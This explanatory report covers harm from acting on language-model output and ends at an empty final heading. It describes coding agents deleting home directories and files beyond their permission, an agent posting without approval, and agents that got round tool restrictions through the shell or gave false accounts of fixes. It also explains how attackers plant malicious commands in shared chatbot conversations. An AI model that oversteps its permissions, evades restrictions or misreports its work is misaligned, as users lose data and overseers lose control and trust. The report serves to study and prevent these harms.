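# Harmful actions that people take because of language model output

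## What does it mean for a model's output to lead someone into a harmful action?

Many people now act on a chatbot's advice, for example by running a command or changing the dose of a medicine. Usually nothing bad happens, but sometimes the advice is wrong or unsafe, and the person who follows it does damage without meaning to.

Early in 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. As The Information first reported, the agent posted its answer on the forum without the colleague's approval. An employee then acted on the advice, which was inaccurate, and for about two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they weren't authorised to access. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

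A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can hold a conversation by predicting one word after another. Text that is likely to come next is not necessarily true. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's controls, so that it can carry out the steps of a task itself.

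### From an answer to a loss

The Meta case follows a sequence found in almost every example of this kind of harm. A model produces an output, and someone believes it or at least complies with it (in experiments, people sometimes follow advice they say they distrust). That person acts, the action does damage, and then someone recovers what they can. The exposure at Meta ended after about two hours, but ending it could not make engineers forget anything they had already seen.

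The harm can be prevented at any step. The employee could have tested the advice on a copy of the system or asked a colleague who knew it well. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes a company spokesperson who argued that the agent had only answered a question, that the employee knew a bot had written the answer, and that "other checks" would have prevented the incident. The spokesperson also said that no user data was mishandled. Meta had an obvious interest in emphasizing the human step, but its description of the mechanism seems right. Nik Kairinos, a critic of such systems who runs an AI safety company, gave much the same description, telling ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access and "just needed a human to trust its output."

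That human step separates the subject from two related problems. In deliberate misuse, a person wants the harm and asks a model for help with it. When an agent acts alone, no person decides to take the step that does the damage. Landymore mentions an example from Amazon, where an in-house coding tool made erroneous changes, including deleting an entire coding environment. The Meta agent also acted on its own when it posted without approval, but the post by itself exposed nothing.

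MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, a database of more than 1,700 risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks, similarly separates "malicious actors" from "false or misleading information" and from "overreliance and unsafe use". It also sorts causes by whether a human or an AI system made the decision and whether they intended the result. In most of the cases here, a person made the decision after the model's release and did not intend the result. Some cases fit more than one category. If a criminal plants a malicious command where a chatbot will pick it up, the criminal intends the harm, but the user who runs the command does not. This report classifies cases by the intention of the person who acts. Someone who approves an agent's request to delete a folder also counts as having made a decision, even if a careless one.

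### How an answer goes bad

Some answers are simply false. Advice to hold down a person who is having a seizure makes injury more likely, whoever follows it.

Other advice is sound in general but wrong for a particular person or computer. Almond milk is a reasonable substitute for cow's milk unless the user is allergic to tree nuts. A command that safely clears a folder on one computer may delete the only copy of someone's thesis on another. The user could often have supplied the missing fact if they had known it mattered.

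A model may also go along with a user's bad idea, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If someone has already decided to stop taking a medicine and asks for reasons to stop, the model may well supply them. An attacker can also tamper with what the model reads, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page (prompt injection), so that the user receives the attacker's command from a source that seems impartial.

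Better factual knowledge helps most when a model would otherwise simply get a fact wrong. It helps less when the model needs to ask the user a question before answering, or when an attacker supplied the information it relies on.

Researchers were classifying dangerous advice before ChatGPT had a mass audience. Mei, Kabir and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems*, separated overtly violent text, such as "punch his face", from text they called covertly unsafe: instructions that contain no violent language but lead to physical harm if someone follows them. Their standard example is "pour water on a grease fire". They traced such text to three faults in a system's information:

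- Limited information, where the system lacks a relevant fact. The almond milk example is theirs, and they called advice of that sort "conditionally unsafe".
- Incompatible information, where two pieces of advice are dangerous together, such as cleaning a stain with bleach and then with rubbing alcohol, which produces toxic chloroform.
- Incorrect information, which covers the seizure advice.

Because the scheme concerns what a system knows, it has no category for agreement with the user or for an attacker's interference.

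*SAFETEXT* (Levy, Allaway and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models produce physically harmful advice. The researchers started from about 17,000 posts on two Reddit forums that specialise in bad advice, many of them jokes. Paid workers picked out the posts that could cause physical harm, and from those, the ones a child might not know to refuse. After the posts were rewritten and other workers added safe alternatives, the dataset held 367 situations and 1,465 pieces of advice. The researchers gave the situations to three models as prompts and had people judge 1,101 completions from each. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, produced physically harmful text in 0.5% of them, and its predecessor GPT-2 in 1.5%. A version of GPT-2 with extra training on commonsense knowledge did worst, at 7%. One GPT-3 completion recommended a combination of ammonia and bleach. These models are obsolete,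 so the rates are only of historical interest. The test also covered only the text the models produced, and nobody received the advice or acted on it.

### What the action damages

Damage to data and devices is the easiest harm to picture and often the easiest to repair. A user can restore a deleted file from a backup in minutes, but may lose it permanently without one. The owner of a stolen password can change it, but the thief will still have any files copied in the meantime.

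Mistakes are harder to reverse when they affect health. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a lawsuit by the family of a woman who died. The family alleges that ChatGPT coached her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine. *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (ARY News, 2026) covers another suit, in which a Florida pastor blames the chatbot's medical advice for a serious health crisis. Both accounts are allegations, but they show that a harmful "action" can be an omission, such as skipping a dose or not seeing a doctor. A patient who later resumes treatment has still lost the weeks in which the disease went untreated.

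Financial and legal harms vary in how reversible they are. The consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee to the Australian government for a report with apparent AI-generated errors, according to an Associated Press headline that *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) cites. A refund undoes much of a financial loss, but someone who misses a court deadline on a chatbot's advice can lose their claim permanently.

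The action can also harm other people, as when a parent gives a child the wrong dose of a medicine or an engineer exposes customers' records. The people harmed never saw the model's answer, so they had no chance to doubt it.

Whether anyone can undo the damage depends partly on the kind of damage and partly on what the person did beforehand. For example, a user who deletes ten years of photographs by running a mistaken command can restore them in ten minutes if they are on a backup drive, but otherwise loses them.

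### Trust, reliance and overreliance

The terms for describing the person's role come from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four relations between people and automation. Use is voluntarily switching an automatic system on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a job without regard for how the people around it will perform. Misuse in this sense involves no bad intention, but in AI policy the word usually refers to a malicious user, so this report uses "overreliance" instead.

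In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone who trusts a person or machine expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. They give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

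For language models, reliance means acting on the output, whatever the person feels about it. Overtrust means believing a system is more reliable than it is for the task at hand, and overreliance means acting on output that is wrong or unsafe. Overtrust and overreliance can occur separately. Suppose a service is right 99 times in 100 and a user knows this. If the user acts on the one wrong answer, that is overreliance without overtrust. Another user may think the service is infallible but receive a correct answer, so the overtrust does no harm in that case.

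Whether people rely on a system depends on more than how much they trust it. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort that the system demands as other factors. An operator may trust an automatic control but have no time to engage it. Conversely, someone who cannot get a doctor's appointment may doubt a chatbot's answer and follow it anyway, because the alternative is to do nothing. So a survey of how much people trust chatbots is a poor guide to how many will act on a bad answer, and a warning that lowers their trust may not change their behaviour.

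Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, uses Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, which covers two kinds of error. People make commission errors when they follow a wrong suggestion, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a chatbot explains a drug but leaves out an interaction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds of error with conventional software. Correct advice from the software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%.

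The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they viewed AI favourably or if the correction took extra work. Language models may add another difficulty. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation makes it harder to think of an alternative. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect.

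### A formula for expected harm

The chain translates into a product of four terms:

Expected harm = P(output is bad) × P(followed, given bad) × P(damage, given followed) × size of the unrecovered damage

P stands for probability, and the result is the average harm per answer. Multiplying it by the number of answers gives the total harm. The probability that someone follows a bad answer is the wrong-advice following rate, which differs from how often people follow advice in general. A careful user might follow nine in ten good answers but only one in ten bad ones.

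Since the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the harm if the others stay the same, but they often change too. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, an old model gives bad advice 4% of the time and a new one 2%. In every column, one in ten of the bad answers that people follow does damage, and each such case leaves an unrecovered loss of $1,000.

| | Answers per year | Bad answers | Share of bad answers followed | Harm per answer | Total harm |
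|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000,000 | 4% | 25% | $1.00 | $1,000,000 |
| New model, same habits | 1,000,000 | 2% | 25% | $0.50 | $500,000 |
| New model, more use | 2,500,000 | 2% | 25% | $0.50 | $1,250,000 |
| New model, less checking | 1,000,000 | 2% | 60% | $1.20 | $1,200,000 |
| New model, more use and less checking | 2,500,000 | 2% | 60% | $1.20 | $3,000,000 |

If people's habits stay the same, the better model halves the harm. If they use it two and a half times as much, total harm rises above the old level even though each answer is safer. If they check so much less that the share of bad answers they follow more than doubles, each answer becomes more dangerous than before. Total harm rises when the growth in use, multiplied by the growth in that share, exceeds the factor by which the error rate fell. The share cannot exceed 100%, which limits the effect of less checking.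 If people already followed 60% of the old model's bad answers, less checking alone could not cancel a halving of the errors.

There is reason to expect that people will check output somewhat less as systems improve. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. Each failure may also do more harm. According to a presentation hosted by NASA, more automation increases both the benefits when it works and the problems when it fails. Neither source gives numbers for language models, so the 60% in the table remains a guess.

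The number of accidents can rise even while models improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that incidents related to misuse and user safety are increasing. Without knowing how many times people used the models, we cannot tell whether the answers got worse, people checked them less, or more people were asking.

The formula uses a single average for all errors, but errors about recipes and errors about drug interactions differ in how often people notice them and in how much harm they do. A serious estimate would calculate each category separately and add the results. The formula also counts gross harm, including harm to people who would have found the same bad advice through a web search. An estimate of the harm the model caused would have to subtract that. The formula also leaves out the losses that good answers prevent, and most of the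 extra 1.5 million answers in the table are good, so some of them would have prevented losses.

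## How can a command suggested by a model destroy data or expose a computer?

A bad command can do harm as soon as the user presses Enter. Most bad advice takes longer, so someone who gets a bad tip about money may reconsider it overnight. The computer runs the command as written, even if the user wanted something else and the model described its effect incorrectly.

### What a shell does with a line of text

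A shell is a program that reads a line of text and starts the program that the line names. Bash is common on Linux, zsh is the usual shell on Macs, and Windows has PowerShell and the older cmd. People type into a shell through a window called a terminal, and each line they enter is a shell command.

A command run in a shell has the user's own rights, so it can delete any file the user can delete, wherever the user found the command. Docker, which sells isolated environments for running agents, describes a case from October 2025 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began deleting files from the top-level directory of a developer's Linux system. The log showed thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders, which the developer did not own, but he lost every file he did own. The permissions had protected the operating system, which anyone can download again, but not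 his work. A command that begins with `sudo` runs with administrator rights and can destroy the operating system as well.

The shell also rewrites the line before it starts anything. A tilde (~) is short for the home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents, photographs and settings. An asterisk stands for any run of characters in a file name, and a dollar sign marks a variable, which is a name for some stored text. The command `echo` only prints what it receives, so it is a safe way to watch the rewriting happen:

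| Maria types | The screen shows |
|---|---|
| `echo ~` | /home/maria |
| `echo '~'` | ~ |
| `echo *.txt` | the name of every text file in the current folder |
| `echo $HOME` | /home/maria |
| `echo "$BACKUP/"` | / |

In the last row, the variable has no value, so the shell replaces it with nothing. That leaves a lone slash, which on Linux and Macs means the top of the file system. If Maria typed `rm`, the program that deletes files, instead of `echo`, it would receive the same text. Many versions of `rm` won't delete the top of the file system, but they will delete a home directory.

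Files that people delete from a desktop window usually go to a bin, but `rm` deletes files without moving them there. With the `-r` option it also deletes folders and everything inside them, and with `-f` it does so without a confirmation prompt. Docker also describes a man who let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, tidy his wife's desktop. He had given it permission to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. The folder held between 15,000 and 27,000 files, and none of them went to the Trash. He recovered them because Apple's online storage kept deleted files for 30 days.

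### The file named "~"

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, mention an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead. Docker describes a very similar accident from November 2025, with a folder in place of the file. The sequence is short:

1. An item whose whole name is "~" sits in a project folder, say /home/maria/project. In Docker's example, Claude Code had created it earlier by mistake. This can happen because the tilde is an abbreviation only to the shell, and a program that makes a folder by another route may take the character literally.
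2. The agent writes `rm -rf ~`. To a person reading quickly, this looks like a command to remove the stray item.
3. Before starting `rm`, the shell replaces the tilde with /home/maria.
4. `rm` receives only the address /home/maria. The tilde has gone by then, so the program has no way to detect the mistake.
5. `rm` works through the documents, photographs and stored passwords. Maria owns all of them, so the operating system permits every deletion.
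6. The stray item goes too, since the project folder is inside the home directory.

Two extra characters would have prevented this. `./~` means "the item called ~ in this folder", and the shell leaves that tilde alone.

An otherwise correct deletion command can also include the user's home directory. In December 2025 a Mac user asked Claude Code to clean up an old project, and the agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items were folders in the project, but `~/` is the home directory. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Claude's diagnosis of the log, which identified that last item as the catastrophic one. Docker's account blames the trailing slash, but `~` alone would have done the same damage. The user lost everything in that directory, including the Mac's store of passwords, so Claude Code could no longer log in.

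A mishandled variable can also make a command delete the wrong files. In July 2026 developers reported that GPT-5.6, then a new OpenAI model, was deleting files and, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, whole production databases. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, investigated a handful of the file deletions. According to his explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the model typically tried to point the variable `$HOME` to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Most of these users had given Codex full access to the computer and were running it without a sandbox, which limits the files a program can touch. OpenAI fixed the fault that August, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

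### Other routes to damage

A command can be correct except for its scope. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student's post on OpenAI's user forum, describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. Codex began deleting files across the entire C: drive instead. The student noticed only when error messages appeared for files that Windows was protecting, after Codex had deleted about 700 GB.

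A one-character error in a command can select the wrong files. The command `find /workspace -type f -amin +60` lists files that nobody has opened in the past hour, but changing the plus to a minus makes it list the files that somebody has opened in that time. Both versions are valid and neither produces a warning. If the next step is to delete everything on the list, a user who runs the version with the minus sign loses whatever they were working on.

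A shell treats a space as the end of a name, so without quotation marks, a folder called Old Notes reaches the program as two items, "Old" and "Notes". A delete command could then remove a separate folder called Notes, if there is one. Quoting gets harder when one shell passes a command to another. *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* (Herter, 2026) recounts a Reddit user's story about a script for removing Python's temporary folders. The script ran in PowerShell but passed the deletion to cmd. It escaped its quotation marks with a backslash where PowerShell needs a backtick, and cmd interpreted the stray backslash as the top of the current drive. The script had also turned off confirmation. Gizmochina (2026) adds that the drive held the user's project files.

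Some commands run code from another file, so reading the command doesn't show what it will do. Many legitimate programs tell users to install them by pasting a single line that downloads a script and runs it immediately. The line shows the script's address but not its contents. Local files pose the same problem. Zhong and colleagues point out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it is approving whatever the file contains. Criminals exploit the habit of pasting install commands by planting malicious ones where people will find them, as the next section describes.

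Other commands expose a computer without destroying anything. A firewall controls which outside connections a computer accepts on each numbered port. Suppose someone wants to see the photographs on their home computer while travelling, and a model suggests opening a port. The advice seems to work, because the photographs appear on their phone. But anyone else on the internet can now try the same port, and automated programs constantly scan for open ones. If the photo software has no password or has a known flaw, a stranger can get in.

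Advice to switch off a security feature is also deceptive, because the annoying message does go away. Monge IT Consulting's *When to Trust AI Tech Answers (And When to Call Us)* (2026) says that the firm's staff have seen chatbots confidently suggest disabling two of the Mac's protections. Gatekeeper checks where downloaded apps come from, and System Integrity Protection stops even an administrator from changing core system files. The firm considers switching off System Integrity Protection "almost never necessary". People notice a deleted home directory within minutes, but the harm from turning off Gatekeeper to install one app may come a year later, when they have forgotten about it and run something malicious.

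### What the model doesn't know about the computer

A chatbot has only the information the user has typed or uploaded, which may not include which operating system is running or which folder the terminal is open in. The chatbot could prompt the user for these details, but the user may not know them.

An agent is better placed because it can list folders and read files, but what it finds can mislead it. A Windows junction, for example, looks like an ordinary folder but points to another one. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes a loss in 2026 to this feature, and *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the deletion took just over 100 seconds. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a computer held only empty placeholders for 110 legal documents in Apple's online storage. Claude Cowork copied the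 placeholders, presumably treating them as the documents, and then deleted the originals.

An agent's information can also go out of date. Another report in the collection describes a user who interrupted Claude Code during a task. After the interruption, the shell was no longer in the intended subfolder of temporary files, so a command to delete everything in the current folder ran in the main project folder. The command would have been the same in either folder, so reading it more carefully would not have revealed the error.

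Instructions used to test models can also lack necessary information. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) had to correct a widely used test before measuring how well models translate plain language into commands. The test paired each of 224 instructions with a supposedly correct command, but 102 pairs contained errors and 11 were duplicates. In 57 pairs, about a quarter, the instruction described something impossible or left out information that the task needed. People had selected these instructions by hand for a benchmark, so a user in a hurry will probably write worse ones.

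The researchers then built a new test of 300 tasks, with two correct commands for each. They ran the model's command and a correct one in identical copies of a Linux system, and had a language model judge whether the results matched. They had to run the commands because Bash is a full programming language, so no method can always work out what a command will do just by reading it. The models they tested, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT families, failed by adding extra text around the command, choosing a program that could not do the job, or writing invalid Bash. Better prompting, extra training and similar measures improved accuracy by up to 32%.

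Those models are now well out of date. A bigger limitation is that the test counts every failure equally. Invalid Bash usually produces only an error message, whereas the command that deleted the Mac user's home directory was valid. A model that makes fewer mistakes overall could still be more dangerous if more of its remaining mistakes are valid but destructive commands, and an accuracy score would not show this.

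### Commands that people paste

Nearly all the cases so far involve agents, which write a command and run it themselves, sometimes without the user's approval. When a chatbot suggests a command, a person has to copy it into a terminal, and so has at least one chance to stop. This may be safer, but there is very little evidence about how often people paste a bad command.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, found no study of how language models affect the security habits of people who don't program, and asked computer repair shops in Germany whether customers had come in after following a chatbot's instructions. Shops in Bonn and Schweinfurt had not seen a case, but Alexey Lavrov, who repairs computers in Munich, had seen several. Chatbots had encouraged people with a failing hard drive to run tests and restart the machine repeatedly, which can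 worsen the damage. Lavrov thinks the chatbots go along with the customer's wish to fix the problem alone even when that is impossible, which would be a form of sycophancy.

Three shops are too few to support an estimate, and individual cases are hard to find and often turn out to be mild. In *Did I just brick my SAS drive?*, a thread on the discussion site Lemmy, a self-described complete beginner had run commands from ChatGPT to reformat a troublesome drive and feared it was ruined. The drive held no data, and another member solved the problem. A different member said that his games had been running badly at random for about a year and forums had been no help, but ChatGPT's first answer identified the cause.

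Such accidents may go unreported. A developer whose agent deletes a folder has a log of what happened and a public page for reporting faults, while someone who pastes a bad command has neither and may be embarrassed. The beginner on Lemmy got replies such as "ChatGPT didn't fry your drive. You fried your drive." The people who contact Monge IT Consulting are a sample biased in the other direction, since many want the firm to check an answer. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that these accidents are rare. The two groups are also becoming more alike as people outside software start to use agents. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a professor who lost a year of lecture notes as well as the syllabus.

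Researchers know more about the quality of models' security advice. NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* summarises two studies by Vijay Prakash and colleagues. In the first, from 2025, experts assessed models' answers to 900 questions that ordinary users might ask, across seven areas of security. They repeatedly found outdated or incomplete guidance, wrong steps in procedures, exaggerated claims about what a technology can do, and excessive encouragement to buy security products. Wrong steps matter most here because a user who doesn't understand a procedure can only follow it literally.

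The other study, from 2026, dealt with people whose partner or someone else close to them uses technology to control or harass them. Even accurate advice can be dangerous for them. Removing spyware from a phone is normally sensible, but if an abusive partner is watching through it, he will know that the victim has found it. Removing it may provoke him and may also destroy evidence. The researchers therefore want evaluations to cover what happens if the user follows the advice. Many of the commands in this section would fail by that standard, even though they are correct by textbook standards.

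### What 290 complaints about agents contain

Zhong and colleagues assembled the largest collection of cases so far: 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, supplied 205 of them. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from a US government database of security flaws. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32, Copilot for 28 and eight other products for the remaining 35. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classified 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

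Only 158 of the reports were incidents, meaning that someone confirmed actual harm. Another 49 were exploits, in which someone demonstrated that an attack would work, and 83 described a weakness without showing any effect. Agents overwrote or otherwise wrongly changed files in 44% of the 207 incidents and exploits, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. In 42%, the damage reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

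Among the reports that said whether the user could recover, 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent (23% total, 17% partial). In 29%, the user could recover with a lot of work, for example from backups, and in 31% the user could recover easily. The user noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reports that covered the user's awareness. Among the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent continued without acknowledging the harm in 68% and gave a false account in 11%, such as claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there.

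The researchers also looked for causes across all 290 reports, in the model, in the surrounding software that runs its commands, and in the user:

| Source of the cause | Reports | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), ignored or lost instructions (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Surrounding software | 218 | Protections that failed (147), rules that did not suit the task (130) |
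| User | 105 | Automatic approval of everything (80), approval requests too unclear to judge (31) |

The three totals add up to 491, so at least 101 reports had causes in more than one of these places. One Cursor user, for example, turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection was too rigid to allow a reasonable task, the user turned it off entirely, and the model then deleted far more than the user wanted. Fixing any one of these three problems might have prevented the loss.

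Protections often failed because they checked the wording of a command. A rule that blocks `rm` does not block the many other ways to delete a file, and in 77 reports agents got around a restriction on their built-in tools by using the shell. Clear instructions to the model were also unreliable. In 28 reports, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context window during a long session.

The table may overstate the role of the surrounding software, even if that software is the main cause. Seven in ten of the reports came from GitHub, where people go specifically to complain about software, and someone who blames their own carelessness has less reason to post there.

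### Why the collection gives no rate

Measuring how risky agents are would require dividing the number of accidents by the number of times people used agents. The study counts 158 incidents, but most accidents probably never reach a public website. It also has no count of how often people used agents, and millions of people use these products. As an illustration rather than an estimate, 158 incidents would be about one in 6,300 sessions if there were a million sessions, and about one in 6.3 million if there were a billion.

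Comparisons between products fail for the same reason. Claude Code has the most reports, which could mean it is the most dangerous, has the most users, or has users who report accidents more often. The 40% figure for permanent losses also covers only reported cases. People who quickly restore a file rarely post about it, so the share among all accidents is probably lower. Leaks, however, may be underrepresented in the reports, since people can't report a stolen password they never notice.

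The companies have much better data. Sottiaux said the GPT-5.6 deletions happen "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. OpenAI can presumably count Codex sessions, so it could give a number instead.

### Who bears the loss

The user who runs a destructive command is the first to be harmed. They lose the files, then try recovery software or pay a repair shop. If the files belonged to customers or an employer, those owners are harmed too.

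The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who claims under it has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. People can also claim for the destruction or corruption of data.

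The directive does not cover data that the owner uses for work, even partly. It would cover fifteen years of family photographs, but not the lecture notes or most of what coding agents delete. A user who can restore the data for free, for instance from a backup, may not have suffered a loss as the directive defines it. A court can also reduce or refuse compensation if the user was partly at fault, and companies will no doubt argue that anyone who switched off the sandbox was.

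It is less clear whether the directive covers commands that people paste themselves. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so the publisher of a computer manual is not liable under the directive for a misprinted command. An agent that runs a command deleting a folder looks like defective software, but a chatbot that displays the same command for a person to copy looks more like the manual, even though software generated the text for that user. Until courts decide which comparison fits, someone who pastes a bad command will probably bear the loss.

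## How do attackers use chatbots to get people to run malicious commands?

Most of the commands in the previous section caused damage by accident. Criminals also write harmful commands on purpose and persuade people to run them, and they did this before they started using chatbots.

The common name for this fraud is ClickFix. An advert or email usually leads the victim to a page that looks like a test for proving you are human. When the victim ticks the box, the page automatically copies a command to their clipboard, then shows instructions to finish the test by pressing a few keys. The first keys open the Run box in Windows, the next paste the command into it, and Enter runs it.

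Microsoft first saw the technique between March and June 2024, in emails with an attachment that showed a fake Word error and a "How to fix" button. Early versions sent people to a terminal, where Windows warns users who paste several lines at once. Microsoft suspects that the warning deterred some victims, and that criminals switched to the Run box because most people don't know what it is for.

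### Why a pasted command escapes the usual checks

When a Mac user downloads an app, the browser attaches a hidden mark to the file. The mark triggers Gatekeeper, which checks whether a known developer signed the app and whether Apple has scanned it for malware. A program downloaded through a terminal command normally has no mark, so those checks don't start. On Windows, a ClickFix command often loads the malware straight into memory, so antivirus software has no new file to scan. Security software may still detect the malware from its behavior, but only after it has started running.

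Automated scans of web pages can fail too. Microsoft (2026) tracked more than 250 domains in one campaign against Mac users. The sites examined each visitor's browser and graphics hardware and showed the malicious page mainly to those who seemed to be using a real Mac. Automated scanners got a blank page or a harmless-looking business site.

### How common ClickFix is

The best-known figure comes from Microsoft (2025), the company's annual *Digital Defense Report*, in which ClickFix accounted for 47% of attacks, ahead of phishing at 35%. These percentages describe how attackers first got in, and they cover only notifications from Defender Experts, a Microsoft team that hunts for threats on the networks of paying customers. In the report's separate figures from Microsoft's incident response team, which investigates breaches, all social engineering apart from phishing came to 10%. Many of the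 attacks behind the notifications probably never became serious enough for an investigation.

Newer figures from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Xiang's *What's Trending* (2026), written for the security company ReliaQuest, and Cisco Talos (2026) are no easier to compare:

| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Defender Experts | Year to mid-2025 | Notifications to customers | ClickFix 47%, phishing 35% |
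| Microsoft, incident response | Year to mid-2025 | Investigations | Social engineering 10%, phishing 6%, unknown 20% |
| Mandiant | 2025 | Intrusions it investigated | Flaws in software 32%, the largest category |
| ReliaQuest | December 2025 to February 2026 | Activity meant to evade defences | ClickFix over 44% |
| Cisco Talos | One quarter of 2026 | Investigations | Phishing in over half |

ClickFix is clearly widespread, but none of these figures measures the wrong-advice following rate, which here is the share of people who run the command after seeing the page. Calculating that rate would require counting everyone who saw the page but didn't run the command. The figures also don't separate the campaigns that use chatbots from the rest.

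All of this evidence comes from security vendors, which see only their own customers. Those are mostly organisations that pay for security monitoring, so the data leaves out people at home with unmonitored computers. Vendors also have a commercial reason to publicise new threats. Sophos's findings are more modest. It reviewed its cases from the year to June 2026 and confirmed 34 that involved what it calls adversarial AI activity, a category that also includes attackers who build malware with AI.

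The technique has become cheap to use. RH-ISAC's *Current ClickFix Threat Landscape Developments* says that complete kits sell for $250 a month and that Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, has adopted the method. It also cites the security company ESET, which measured a 517% rise in ClickFix activity from late 2024 to the first half of 2025, though the technique was new, so the rise started from a small base.

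In four out of five cases, people now reach ClickFix pages through search results rather than email, according to data from the browser security company Push reported in *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026). People searching for computer help already expect to find instructions, so a criminal who gets a page into the results doesn't need to invent a problem.

### A search for disk space

On 5 December 2025 the security company Huntress investigated an alert about data leaving a customer's Mac. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the user had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS". Two of the top results were chatbot conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with xAI's Grok, hosted on the companies' real websites. An attacker had prepared the conversations and made them public with the "share" feature, which gives a conversation its own web address.

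The user opened the ChatGPT conversation. It had numbered steps and assurances that the clean-up would not touch personal data, and it supplied a command to paste into the terminal. The user ran it, and the theft followed:

1. The command downloaded and ran a script. The script's address was in an encoded form, so a person reading the command could not see where it led.
2. The script asked for the "System Password" and silently checked that the answer was correct.
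3. It used the password to get administrator rights and installed AMOS, short for Atomic macOS Stealer. AMOS is an infostealer, a type of malware that copies passwords and other valuable data.
4. AMOS is built to collect passwords saved in browsers, the contents of the Mac's password store and cryptocurrency wallets, and to send them to the attacker. This version also replaced two popular wallet apps, if it found them, with fakes that asked for the owner's recovery phrase.
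5. A background program restarted AMOS within a second whenever it stopped, and started it again after a reboot.

After pasting the command, the user only had to type the password. Password requests are normal during maintenance, so this one probably raised little suspicion.

Huntress lists five kinds of trust that the attack relied on. The user had a sensible reason for each of them, but none was evidence that the command was safe:

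| What the user trusted | Reason for trusting it | What it actually showed |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | The conversation was near the top of the results | Someone had paid for the position or manipulated the ranking |
| Domain | The page was on OpenAI's website | OpenAI hosted the page |
| Format | It looked like any other ChatGPT answer | Someone had made it with ChatGPT |
| Content | Real maintenance sometimes uses the terminal | The topic was plausible |
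| Habit | People often paste commands from forums and chatbots | Earlier commands had done no obvious harm |

Huntress at first said that the search rankings had been manipulated. But IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* reports that Huntress analyst Jonathan Semon said the customer had clicked a sponsored result. Google told IT Brew that it had suspended the advertising accounts linked to the campaigns, so the attacker probably paid for the position.

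Huntress also says the incident was not ClickFix, because there was no fake check that the user is human or similar lure. Other companies use the term for any fraud that gets people to paste a malicious command, which includes this incident.

### Did ChatGPT write the command?

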